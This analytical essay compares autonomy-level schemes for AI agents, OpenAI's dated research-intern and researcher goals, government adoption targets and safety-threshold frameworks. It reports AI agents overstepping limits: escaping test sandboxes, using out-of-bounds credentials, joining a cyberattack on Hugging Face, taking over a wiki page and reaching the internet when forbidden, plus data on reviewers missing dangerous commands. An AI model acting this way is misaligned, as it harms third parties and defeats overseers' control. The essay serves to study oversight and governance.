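A standard statistical rule indicates how much evidence such a gate might require. If an agent completes a run of similar, independent tasks without a failure, then with 95% confidence:

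highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of tasks

An agent must complete about 300 tasks without a failure to support a claim that it fails less than 1% of the time, and about 3,000 for 0.1%. The evidence applies only to the model and tools that produced it. A company that completes 1,000 tasks a month and replaces its model every two months would never reach 3,000 with the same system. It would have to run tests in parallel, accept weaker evidence or keep people involved for longer.

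### What the schemes take from driving

Jim Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, borrowed the most from driving. Reavis (2026), in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, proposed six levels that deliberately echo J3016:

- Level 0: the AI informs and people act.
- Level 1: a person approves each action.
- Level 2: a person approves a whole plan.
- Level 3: the AI acts alone within set limits and refers other cases to a person.
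- Level 4: people watch for anything unusual and step in.
- Level 5: the AI sets its own goals, which Reavis considers unsuitable for any company today.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their autonomy scale from SAE's driving automation levels, and Morris and colleagues took the same levels as a model for discussing policy and progress clearly. Feng's user roles draw little on driving. Zheng and colleagues object to the driving analogy because it tends to conflate what a system can do with what it is allowed to do.

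Cheng and colleagues compare their stages to the development of self-driving, which they inaccurately describe as a gradual move from assistance to autonomy. Neither Google nor Mercedes went through the driving levels in order, so the history of driving doesn't support moving in stages. That approach may still be sensible for office agents, since a company can try the same agent with more and less supervision.

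None of these schemes gives a year for any level, although OpenAI, which has its own five stages, has set dated research goals. The schemes therefore create no schedule pressure by themselves, but a company could add dates to one, as carmakers did with J3016.

### One coding agent under six schemes

Suppose a company has an agent that can edit files, run tests and deploy the result to the company's website. At first a developer approves each step. Later the agent does the whole job alone and then gives the developer a summary. The agent is hypothetical and some of the level definitions are loose, so the placements below involve judgment.

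| Scheme | Approval at each step | Summary at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Level 1 if the developer plans the work, Level 4 if the agent does | Level 5 |
| Morris and colleagues | Level 2, consultant | Level 5, agent |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy 2 | Autonomy 4 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Capability 4, permission 3 | Capability 4, permission 4 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Collaborative | Governed autonomy, if the company sets rules and keeps logs |
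| Reavis | Level 1 | Level 3 with enforced limits, Level 4 without |

Every scheme reflects the loss of step-by-step approval, as one would expect of scales of autonomy. The placements in the first column are less reassuring, because a developer who clicks "approve" on every command could be an operator or an approver in Feng's scheme, three levels apart, depending on who devised the plan. That may change from one request to the next.

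Suppose the company goes back to approving each step but replaces the model with a stronger one. Later it keeps the new model and gives the agent access to the customer database.

| Scheme | Stronger model | Access to the database |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Same level, but a certificate would need renewal | Same level, but a certificate would need renewal |
| Morris and colleagues | Capability rises only if the model reaches the next band on most tasks | No change |
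| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Goal complexity or generality may rise | Efficacy may rise |
| Zheng and colleagues | Capability rises only if the agent reaches the top grade | A new risk review may lower permission |
| Cheng and colleagues | Same stage; logs may reveal a change in reliability | Same stage; records list the new permission |
| Reavis | Same level | Same level, with extra controls for sensitive actions |

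The autonomy level stays the same because the developer still approves every step. Any warning the company gets comes from what was added to the levels, which is the certificate, the efficacy score, the risk review or the logs. Even a separate capability grade may miss a large improvement, since advanced coding agents already have the second-highest grade in Zheng's scheme and the highest describes a system that can run entire operations. The certificate is the most sensitive to change, but even a trivial update would require renewing it.

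Changing an agent's model can greatly affect its safety. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 broke out of its sandbox, a closed test environment, less often than its predecessors in controlled tests. In one late-2026 test, according to Help Net Security, it used out-of-bounds credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Yet replacing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.2 in a company's coding agent would not change the agent's autonomy level.

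### Autonomy and risk in real use

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* argues that risk rises with autonomy, and Anthropic's study provides some evidence on whether it does. Anthropic used Claude to score 998,481 actions by customers' agents from 1 to 10 for both autonomy and risk, and then averaged the scores for similar actions.

| Kind of action | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
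| Check that a computer system is working | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trade cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Send meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Deploy fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieve patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Move reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

These examples show that an agent can have high autonomy and low risk, or the reverse. Anthropic picked them from the extremes of each scale, so they do not show that risk generally falls as autonomy rises. The riskiest group it listed, in which agents hid code for stealing access keys, also had a high autonomy score of 8.0, though many such cases were probably security tests.

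The scores don't show whether more autonomy makes a given task more dangerous, either. People may let an agent send reminders unsupervised because little can go wrong, but supervise it closely when a task involves chemicals. A better test would compare the same task with and without supervision. The scores are also rough, because Claude judged each action in isolation and Anthropic could not tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real.

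Only 0.8% of the actions in the sample appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions.

### How approval habits change

The same study examined how people supervise Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

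Anthropic interprets this as users switching from checking every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who dislike the agent also probably give up long before their 750th session, which would leave the more trusting users in the experienced group.

The longest one in a thousand turns nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the typical turn lasted about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth, without jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed along with better models. Autonomy in use can therefore rise without a jump in capability, and may not rise immediately after one.

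These findings complicate the claim that autonomy is a developer's design decision. Anthropic describes it as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". In Claude Code, Anthropic offers several settings, the user picks one, and the model sometimes stops to ask a question. The same product could be at Feng's Level 1 in one session and close to Level 5 in the next. A certificate for the highest level would have to cover the most permissive setting, even if few people used it.

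Approval prompts may offer less protection than they appear to. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* acknowledges that users sometimes tune them out when a task requires dozens. The company therefore added Plan Mode, in which the user reviews and approves the whole plan before work begins. This corresponds to moving from Level 1 to Level 2 on Reavis's scale. It gives the user one decision worth thinking about, but the plan may not reveal a dangerous command the agent chooses later.

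*Approval is not oversight*, a blog post by the software company Unless, relays more worrying figures from Anthropic. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, and human review caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The catch rate is much stronger evidence of poor oversight than the approval rate, which alone proves little because most commands may well deserve approval. Reviewers missed about 86% of dangerous commands, whereas the earlier table of invoice agents assumed that even a hurried approver would miss only 30% of errors.

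Anthropic published the figures, alongside a trial with 1,053 paid testers, when it announced that an automatic mode would become Claude Code's default. Paid testers may take less care than developers whose own websites are at stake, so people might do somewhat better in ordinary work. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits if people find it convenient. But the result fits the behaviour of Google's commuters, who stopped watching the road.

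Anthropic argues that governments should not require a person to approve every action an agent takes, because this would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. The evidence supports that view for routine commands. Approval may still help with rare and serious actions, such as deleting a customer database, because a person who sees one such request a week is more likely to read it than one who sees a hundred requests an hour.

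### Where the comparison with driving breaks down

A car's operating domain might be a set of mapped streets in dry weather. An AI agent's operating domain consists of its tools, accounts and permissions, which someone can change in a minute. When Waymo's cars moved onto freeways, they met hazards that their record on city streets didn't cover. Giving an agent a new password can change its operating domain just as much.

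One advantage of software limits is that a company can enforce them precisely. A car meant to drive only in clear weather can still end up in fog, but an agent can't use a database if the company blocks every route to it. Reavis insists on technical enforcement because a written rule against touching live systems means little if the agent can still log in to them.

The fallback also differs, because a developer can often restore an earlier version of a file, but nobody can undo a collision. But stopping is not always safe for a software agent. If it halts halfway through reorganising a database, it may leave the database unusable, so the agent needs a tested way to restore the previous state.

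Many agents can also run at once. Suppose a coding agent completes 20 tasks a day and causes a serious fault in one of every 1,000 tasks. One copy would cause a fault about every 50 days. If the company runs 500 copies, they will complete 10,000 tasks and cause about ten faults a day, although each copy's autonomy level is unchanged. The developer would also have 10,000 summaries to read each day. Waymo's cars share software too, but Waymo has to buy and equip each additional car, which gives it and its regulators more time to notice a problem.

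Zheng and colleagues grade the capability of the whole system because agents that work together can do more than any of them could alone. Each agent in ExxonMobil's data repair system can carry out a limited task, but together they can find, diagnose and fix a fault, which puts the system one grade higher than the individual agents.

Exposure is harder to measure for agents than for cars because tasks, unlike miles, vary in length. One may take 45 seconds and another 45 minutes. Anthropic can see individual actions by its customers' agents but has no reliable way to group them into sessions, and it often can't tell whether a person checks the work afterwards. To calculate a failure rate comparable to Waymo's crash rate, companies would have to agree on what counts as a task and report how many their agents complete.

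### Coarse levels and responsibility

Supporters of autonomy levels can reply that a scheme doesn't have to measure risk precisely to be useful. Companies need to decide who may authorise an agent and who answers for its mistakes, and a few broad levels may be enough for that.

Reavis suggests that a business owner could authorise a Level 1 agent, while Level 2 would need a manager and the security team, Level 3 a review board, and Level 4 a senior executive who accepts the risk in writing. An employee who wanted to stop approving the coding agent's steps would therefore have to persuade someone more senior. Reviews would also become more frequent, from yearly at Level 1 to perhaps weekly at Level 4.

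Zheng and colleagues similarly use levels to trace the source of a failure. When an agent acts only on request, the person who made the request can correct its mistakes. Once people set goals in advance and no longer supervise the steps, failures are more likely to come from bad instructions or missing limits. If the coding agent takes down the website after a developer approved the deployment, the company would first ask what the developer saw. If the agent was working alone, the company would first look at whoever gave it permission to deploy.

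Keeping levels broad also makes sense because a definition tied to particular models or benchmarks would soon be out of date, and legal and risk staff would have to keep relearning it. On this view, an agent's autonomy level can stay the same when its model changes, provided that someone reviews the new model separately. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) takes this approach, using Feng's five levels to describe an agent's autonomy within a wider assessment of its risk.

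The case is weakest where a level assigns responsibility to a person who can't realistically exercise it. Britain's Law Commissions wanted to spare the user of a self-driving car from blame. An approver, unlike that user, is supposed to watch, but someone who has to judge hundreds of commands a day and will probably miss most of the dangerous ones is not in a much better position. A company that relies on approval could test its reviewers by inserting harmless commands that a careful reviewer should reject. If reviewers miss most of them, the company should change the system before blaming the reviewers.

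## Dates already set for AI agents: OpenAI's research goals and government adoption targets

Most schemes for grading AI agents have no dates. OpenAI's five-stage scale from 2024 had none either, but in October 2025 the company set a target month for each of two research goals. On 6 September 2026, it announced that it had met the first. That summer, it had restricted its own training because agents had attacked another company during testing. China and the United Arab Emirates have also set targets for how widely people use agents.

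### Five stages, then two dates

OpenAI shared its scale with employees in July 2024. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the stages, taken from a company document that Bloomberg had reproduced:

1. Chatbots: AI that can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners: AI that solves problems as well as a person.
3. Agents: AI that can take actions.
4. Innovators: AI that can help with invention.
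5. Organizations: AI that can do the work of an organisation.

At the time, OpenAI believed it was at stage 1 and close to stage 2, according to PYMNTS. A stage 3 agent could spend several days acting for a user.

The stages mix capability with autonomy. Stage 2 concerns how well a system solves problems, and stage 3 concerns whether it acts. A system that helped with an invention only by answering a chemist's questions would fit stage 4 without ever acting on its own. The scale also set no years for reaching the stages, so nobody could have said OpenAI was behind schedule.

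Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, gave the dates in a livestream on 28 October 2025. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes Altman as saying it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes him as wanting to define the automated researcher "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI" (artificial general intelligence), a term with no agreed meaning.

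It is hard to say whether these were forecasts or targets. *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research*, a set of notes on the livestream, includes the warning that "we may be completely wrong about them". *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reported that Altman added in a written recap that OpenAI might "totally fail" and that publishing the goals was in the public interest. These caveats make the goals sound like careful forecasts. But Altman also called them the "core thrust of our research program", and a date that a company organises its research around is a target, even if the company says it may miss it.

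The OECD's *OpenAI Plans Autonomous AI Researcher by 2028* (2025), an entry in its AI incidents monitor, classed the announced plan as a hazard, meaning it could plausibly lead to harm but had not yet done so. This is a small example of a date giving outsiders something to prepare for, although recording a hazard falls far short of acting on it.

Pachocki also presented safety work in five layers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. The layers are the model's values, its handling of instructions, its reliability, its resistance to attack and, outermost, "systemic safety", which covers security and what data and devices the AI can access. OpenAI set dates for the two research goals but not for the safety layers, a difference that became important nine months later, when systemic safety failed. EASA, by contrast, had set dates for its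 own guidance as well as for the aircraft.

### Whether the definition moved

OpenAI described both goals several times over the following year.

| When | Intern, due September 2026 | Researcher, due March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | An intern-level research assistant | A "legitimate" or "true" automated researcher that can run whole projects |
| Spring 2026 | Takes on tasks that would take a person a few days | A system of many agents for problems too large or complex for people |
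| June 2026 | Not described | AI does "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research, alongside its researchers |
| September 2026 | Carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | An automated researcher that works under human supervision |

OpenAI's definition of the intern became clearer in the spring. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described a system that would handle a small number of specific research problems "by itself". Pachocki told Heaven that OpenAI wanted a system to which people could delegate a few days' work. In a podcast interview soon afterwards (The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*), he distinguished the intern from the researcher by how long each could work alone and how precisely someone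 had to specify the task. He had in mind requests such as testing a particular idea for improving a model, and did not expect a system that year that could respond usefully to "Go solve alignment".

The September wording is close to what Pachocki said in the spring. "Under human direction" sounds weaker than "by itself", but "by itself" was Heaven's phrase, and Pachocki said in the same interview that people should stay in charge and set the goals. So it would be unfair to accuse OpenAI of weakening the goal just before the announcement. The bigger change came earlier, when "intern-level", until then an undefined comparison, was defined by task length. Altman's recap had also described an intern running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips used for AI. OpenAI's September announcement didn't give a GPU count, so readers can't check whether it met that part of the goal.

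A more serious weakness is that the goal may have been easy to meet from the start. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* reported in the spring that AI was finishing, over a weekend, experiments that had once taken Pachocki a week to code. On a generous reading of the definition, OpenAI therefore had its intern about six months early, though a strict reading would require the AI to succeed at such tasks most of the time. OpenAI never published the success rate it required.

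The 2028 goal has changed more, but its date is the same. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, understood it as AI that could handle entire research projects autonomously. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, wrote that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing "a significant fraction" of the company's research alongside its human researchers. This version is less specific, because the fraction depends on what one counts. Measured in working hours, it was probably already significant by August 2026, as the figures below show.

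The softer wording may be justified, because Altman and Pachocki also wrote that automating everything would be dangerous, and a goal that keeps researchers involved is safer than one that removes them. But it also makes it harder to check whether OpenAI has met its 2028 date. OpenAI could fix this by publishing the tasks, the required success rate and the permitted amount of human help now, before anyone knows how the 2028 system will perform.

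### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the 6 September announcement, included an unusual amount of data about work inside the company. Its best-known figure is that by mid-August the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, so agents ran for nearly 25 hours for each eight-hour day a person worked. Before June, agents had logged fewer workdays than people, so the ratio at least tripled in about two and a half months.

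As a share of all hours worked, by people and agents together, the calculation is:

3.1 ÷ (3.1 + 1) = 76%

This figure measures effort. Eight hours that an agent spends on a failed approach count the same as eight hours that produce a result, and four agents trying the same problem in parallel count four times. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described the figure as more than three days of research output. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes it more accurately as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, rather than the number of researchers they could replace.

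Use also varies widely among researchers, a group that here includes managers and people who build infrastructure. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of agents a day, while one at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. A fairly small group may therefore account for much of the 3.1 average.

Researchers were also contributing code faster, and in August the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. Agents may have made experiments easier to run. But OpenAI acknowledges that its supply of computing power grew considerably over the same period, and researchers with more chips would run more experiments even without better agents.

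OpenAI also used a scheme from the research group Epoch AI to sort the agents' work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Every phase grew between January and August. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the tokens (fragments of words) that agents wrote. This fits the claim that people still set the priorities, but tokens are a poor measure of planning. A decision to cancel a training run may take one sentence and matter more than ten thousand lines of code. If researchers had begun to follow agents' advice on such decisions, the token count would barely have changed.

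The most informative measure is how often agents finish the tasks researchers give them. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the tasks, and among those whose outcome it could establish, success rates generally rose between January and July. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. These figures exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may include many of the most important research tasks.

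The four-to-eight-hour figure is the closest OpenAI comes to testing its own definition, but those tasks are still much shorter than "a few days" of skilled work, which is perhaps 16 to 40 hours. If agents usually need help with a task that takes half a day to a day, they probably need more with one that takes a week. This doesn't contradict the announcement, because the definition allows human direction and requires only that some of the tasks be that long. But a company that expected such an intern to work alone for a week would be disappointed fairly often.

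Staff behaviour also provided some evidence. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with technical problems saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also declined. Researchers were presumably finding help elsewhere. These signs are modest, but they have the advantage that nobody was trying to improve them.

OpenAI expected overall progress to grow more slowly than the individual measures, because the tasks that agents can't do would take up more of researchers' time and become the new bottleneck. In a hypothetical ten-week project with five weeks of coding, agents that made coding five times faster would cut it to one week, but the whole project would still take six.

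### OpenAI as its own examiner

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected the next day that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the assessment, and that its evidence was mostly about spending. Carmakers also assign their own SAE levels, but driverless taxis operate in public, where other people can count their crashes. OpenAI's intern works inside the company, where no outside body has tested it, and outsiders couldn't repeat the measurements without the company's records.

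The developer and blogger Simon Willison was less suspicious and less impressed, writing that agents had taken off at OpenAI that year "like pretty much everyone else" (Willison, 2026). If so, much of what OpenAI measured may reflect the wider spread of coding agents rather than a milestone specific to its laboratory.

Still, most of the evidence OpenAI's critics use came from OpenAI itself. It disclosed that over half of the successful tasks needed intervention and that agents did little of the planning, which outsiders would not otherwise have known. OpenAI also named a month, reported in that month and explained how it had counted, whereas EASA has left it unclear whether its forecast for 2025 came true. OpenAI argued that governments should require AI companies, including itself, to track this kind of progress publicly. With a legal requirement, governments could fix the definitions and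 appoint someone else to check them, which would answer Gear Live's objection better than further voluntary posts.

### The restrictions of summer 2026

As the September date approached, thousands of agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and got onto the internet, and hundreds took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that the attack caught OpenAI's officials unaware.

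| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI discovers that agents have compromised its research infrastructure, shuts down a service used for training and later restores it with more restrictions |
| Late July to early August | It pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| 7 August | It announces that it cannot rule out "critical" cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model, and restricts work on it further |
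| 18 August | It makes the pause public; some of its largest planned training runs are still on hold |
| 28 August | It restarts a large training run |
| 6 September | It declares the intern goal met, days after starting to release Astra |
| 20 September | An agent under test gets out of its sandbox again |
| 25 September | It reports the escape and pauses training of its most advanced models a second time |

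In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success. The first pause applied only to this stage of training and only to certain models. Other research continued, some of it under stronger controls. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company kept some larger runs paused for longer while it raised safety and security standards for the systems they would run on.

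OpenAI published figures on where its computing power went after 7 August. In the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning it analysed fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These three percentages are enough to work out how large each group was:

17.2% × others = 85% × 59.2% × Astra, so others ≈ 2.9 × Astra

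Astra therefore had about a quarter of the GPUs before the new limits. Out of every 100, the change was roughly as follows.

| Models | Before 7 August | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra class | 25 | 10 |
| All others | 75 | 88 |
| Total | 100 | 98 |

The limits cut work on the restricted model by more than half but total training by only about 2%. OpenAI itself observed that computing power is flexible and that researchers will find another use for it. The August record for experiments per researcher is consistent with this, since OpenAI set it in the same month that it restricted its strongest model. Moving the chips to weaker models improved safety if the danger lay in Astra's particular skills, but the limits achieved very little if the aim was to give safety research time to catch up with AI in general.

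### Whether the scale gave any warning

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that evaluations over the previous few days had found significant advances in coding and cybersecurity. It had reached its conclusion the night before. "Critical" is the top category for cyber risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy that ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities.

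No one could have predicted this from the scale of intern to researcher, which measures how long a system works alone and how vague its instructions can be. Neither shows whether the system can break into computers. OpenAI kept working towards the intern after the finding. Someone who followed only the two dates would have seen a project running on schedule during the weeks when the company found that its agents had attacked another firm and that its next model might be far more dangerous.

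The five stages of 2024 would have been no better. They distinguish a model that explains a vulnerability to an expert from one that exploits it without help, but two agents at stage 3 may still differ greatly in what they can break into.

The dates did give a general warning, because an automated AI researcher has to write and debug complicated software, and the same skills help with finding security flaws. Anyone who took the October 2025 announcement seriously had reason to expect and prepare for better hacking along with better coding. But no one could tell from the announcement how good the hacking would be or when it would arrive. That required a separate test of cyber capability, which OpenAI had. The company would have missed the capability jump only if it had relied on its research milestones alone.

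OpenAI said Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. Whichever models took part were already capable of harm before any evaluation produced the "critical" finding. The attack also shows that agents can act with more autonomy than their developer permits. OpenAI had permitted those agents to act only inside a closed test, and nobody had decided to give them the autonomy they used. A scheme based on what developers permit would therefore have put them at too low a level.

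### Pausing with a date pending

The pause looks at first like good evidence against the charge of schedule pressure, because OpenAI stopped some of the work it cared about most two months before a public target. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called it the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. Competitors were not pausing their work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its own safeguards prevented behaviour that might require such a pause, although Anthropic's models had also broken out of a test environment and into outside organisations.

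The first two steps of the test applied to Uber and Cruise are documented here, since OpenAI published the date and its researchers clearly knew of it. No one is known to have dropped a safeguard because of the date, and the pause is an example of the opposite.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because the pause probably never threatened the date and so did not force OpenAI to choose between safety and its schedule. OpenAI showed that it had met the goal mainly by citing figures on how its staff used agents, and staff could keep using existing agents while new models were delayed. The limits also barely changed total training in the week after 7 August. A better test would be a pause in early 2028, with the AI researcher still unfinished and its target month already public.

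The company was also partly following its Preparedness Framework, which had committed it to pausing development of a model that reached the critical threshold, according to Fortune. This is to the framework's credit, because a promise made in advance is harder to argue away when a release is close. But Astra's share of the GPUs fell by 59.2%, so some work on the model continued. Much of it may have been safety testing, as most Astra-class runs had been between 20 July and 6 August. OpenAI did not say what the runs that remained after 7 August were for, so an outsider can't judge how fully it kept the promise.

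The second escape counts against the company. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that an agent working on a search task found a way to send questions to a public chatbot, though it was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI admitted that the incident had exposed a gap in its network controls. It had restarted its large run on 28 August, about three weeks earlier, after putting in place new requirements that were evidently not sufficient.

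Nobody has produced a document or witness showing that OpenAI hurried its repairs to be ready for September, though the timing fits. The release of Astra is a more convincing source of pressure, since customers were waiting for that model and competitors were selling their own, while no revenue depended on calling a collection of agents an intern. It is also quite possible that engineers took all the time they wanted and missed the gap anyway.

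The second pause had better terms than the first. OpenAI promised to keep it in place until the company had confirmed that the gap was closed and had run further attacks on its own system to look for other gaps. This made the pause a gate, because ending it depended on evidence, but OpenAI would still decide for itself whether the evidence was good enough.

### What came out afterwards

When OpenAI declared its goal met, the public knew about only some of its agents' misbehaviour. A few days earlier, news had come out that another group of its agents had taken over a page on a German wiki, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed. By 26 September, Kahn wrote, the company had acknowledged dozens more incidents. They included leaks of ChatGPT users' private images and several cyberattacks, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia. Fortune reported that OpenAI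 had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. That is fewer than "dozens", perhaps because one case can cover several incidents.

Most of these cases therefore came before the restrictions of 20 July. Until it reported the September escape, OpenAI had disclosed no incidents occurring after that date, which suggested the new controls were working. But outsiders could not assume the company had found every incident. Transluce, an independent AI research organisation, said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and OpenAI had not replied to questions about this when Kahn's article appeared.

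Nineteen cases are difficult to interpret without knowing how many hours the agents ran. OpenAI published agent-workdays only as a ratio to human workdays and did not give the number of researchers. Agents also ran far more in August than in May, so an equal number of incidents in the two months would have meant a lower rate in August. If OpenAI published the total hours and the date of each incident, others could calculate how the rate changed and judge whether its agents were becoming safer.

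None of this misbehaviour counted against the intern goal, because the definition requires a system to complete research tasks under human direction but not to stay within its permissions. The September data also include no rate of unauthorised actions. An employer judging a human intern would ask whether the intern stayed within their permissions as well as whether they completed the work. A definition for 2028 could make staying within permissions a condition, so that an automated researcher that breaks out of its test environment fails however good its research is.

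OpenAI kept the March 2028 date in its September announcement and reported "strong progress" towards it, but conceded that it did not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. In an essay published the same day, Pachocki said he hoped for voluntary slowdowns, and in November the company's leaders proposed that AI developers agree on limits to capability. Any of these could delay the automated researcher, but OpenAI has not explained what would happen to the date if its safety work fell behind.

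### Governments that date adoption

Some governments have set targets for how widely people use agents by a given date, regardless of how autonomous the agents are. In August 2025 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through the economy and public services. The plan sets a target penetration rate for new AI devices and agents of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

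The 70% target is worded so loosely that officials will find it easy to meet. It counts devices and agents together, so officials could reach 70% largely through phones and computers with AI features, even if few people let an agent do anything important. China's combined sales forecast for Level 2 and Level 3 cars had the same weakness. The plan also does not specify whether the percentage refers to people, companies or products.

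For safety, an adoption target works differently from a target for autonomy. In the harm-rate product it raises exposure. If use rises from 70% to 90% and everything else stays the same, harm rises by about 29%:

90 ÷ 70 = 1.29

An agent that asks for approval at every step counts towards the adoption target just as much as one that never asks, so the target gives nobody a direct reason to remove human approval. But it could weaken supervision indirectly, because a company that adopts agents faster than it trains staff will have people approving more actions than they can read. Early adopters may also have chosen the safest uses, so raising the percentage in later years may require riskier ones.

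China's plan calls for risk assessment, monitoring and emergency response, and for stricter treatment of some uses than others. But neither adoption target depends on officials completing these tasks. If monitoring found in 2027 that agents were causing serious losses, the plan would still aim for more than 90% adoption by 2030. The plan also gives ministries and local governments a number to report for adoption but none for safety. Regulators could, however, intervene under other rules.

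In 2026, the United Arab Emirates set a target for using agentic AI in its own government. A government has more control over agents it uses itself than over those used across a whole economy, because it can choose their tasks, keep the logs and stop an agent that makes mistakes. It also has a conflict of interest, as Japan's transport ministry does, because the officials who must meet the target may also judge whether an agent is ready.

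An agent that renews parking permits and one that refuses residence visas would each count as one service towards the target, but someone wrongly refused a visa can lose their job and home. A department under pressure to raise its total would sensibly begin with the permits and turn to the visas later, when the date was closer and the easy services had run out. Publishing each service's error rate and successful appeals alongside the total would show whether quality was holding up. A department should be able to leave a service out of the target if its agent fails those checks.

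## Alternatives to dated autonomy: safety thresholds, waiting periods and deadlines for safeguards

Letting a government department leave a failing agent out of its adoption total would add a condition to its adoption target. A threshold framework sets conditions without setting an adoption target. Under such a framework, an AI company names a dangerous capability in advance, explains how it will look for it, and describes the safeguards a model with that capability would need.

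### How a threshold framework works

The two best-known frameworks are voluntary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is in its ninth version, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second. OpenAI (2026) still calls its framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have drawn on frameworks like these, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

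| Step | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name a capability | Help with known chemical or biological weapons; help with novel ones; sabotage by AI that people rely on for sensitive work; automated research | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, each with a "High" and a "Critical" threshold |
| Test for it | Staff weigh all the evidence in a report every three to six months | Staff run automated tests and closer expert studies |
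| Require a safeguard | Company plans for each threshold, plus stricter recommendations for the whole industry | At High, before release; at Critical, during development as well |
| Decide | The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group |

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the most relevant to autonomy. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches double its normal rate and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling is a demanding condition because progress multiplies. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, the combined gain is ninefold, and double the rate means two such years in one:

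9 × 9 = 81-fold gain in a year

Anthropic's experts judge whether this has happened from many kinds of evidence, rather than from any single test, and publish their judgment in a "Risk Report". If they find that a model in internal use poses much greater risks of sabotage or runaway research than any they have analysed publicly, they have 30 days to publish an analysis.

Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic thinks any developer should make a strong argument that nobody, including a leading state's hackers or the developer's own chief executive, could use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to keep logs of all critical development work, assess its models' alignment and get at least one outside review. It does not promise to meet the full standard it recommends for the industry if its competitors don't.

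Anthropic's chief executive and scaling officer decide whether the evidence is good enough. The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, see the report afterwards. They have to approve it only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. The trust can ask for an outside review at any time. Usually, though, the company's own leaders judge whether its model may proceed, and OpenAI's arrangement is similar.

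### What changed as the thresholds came near

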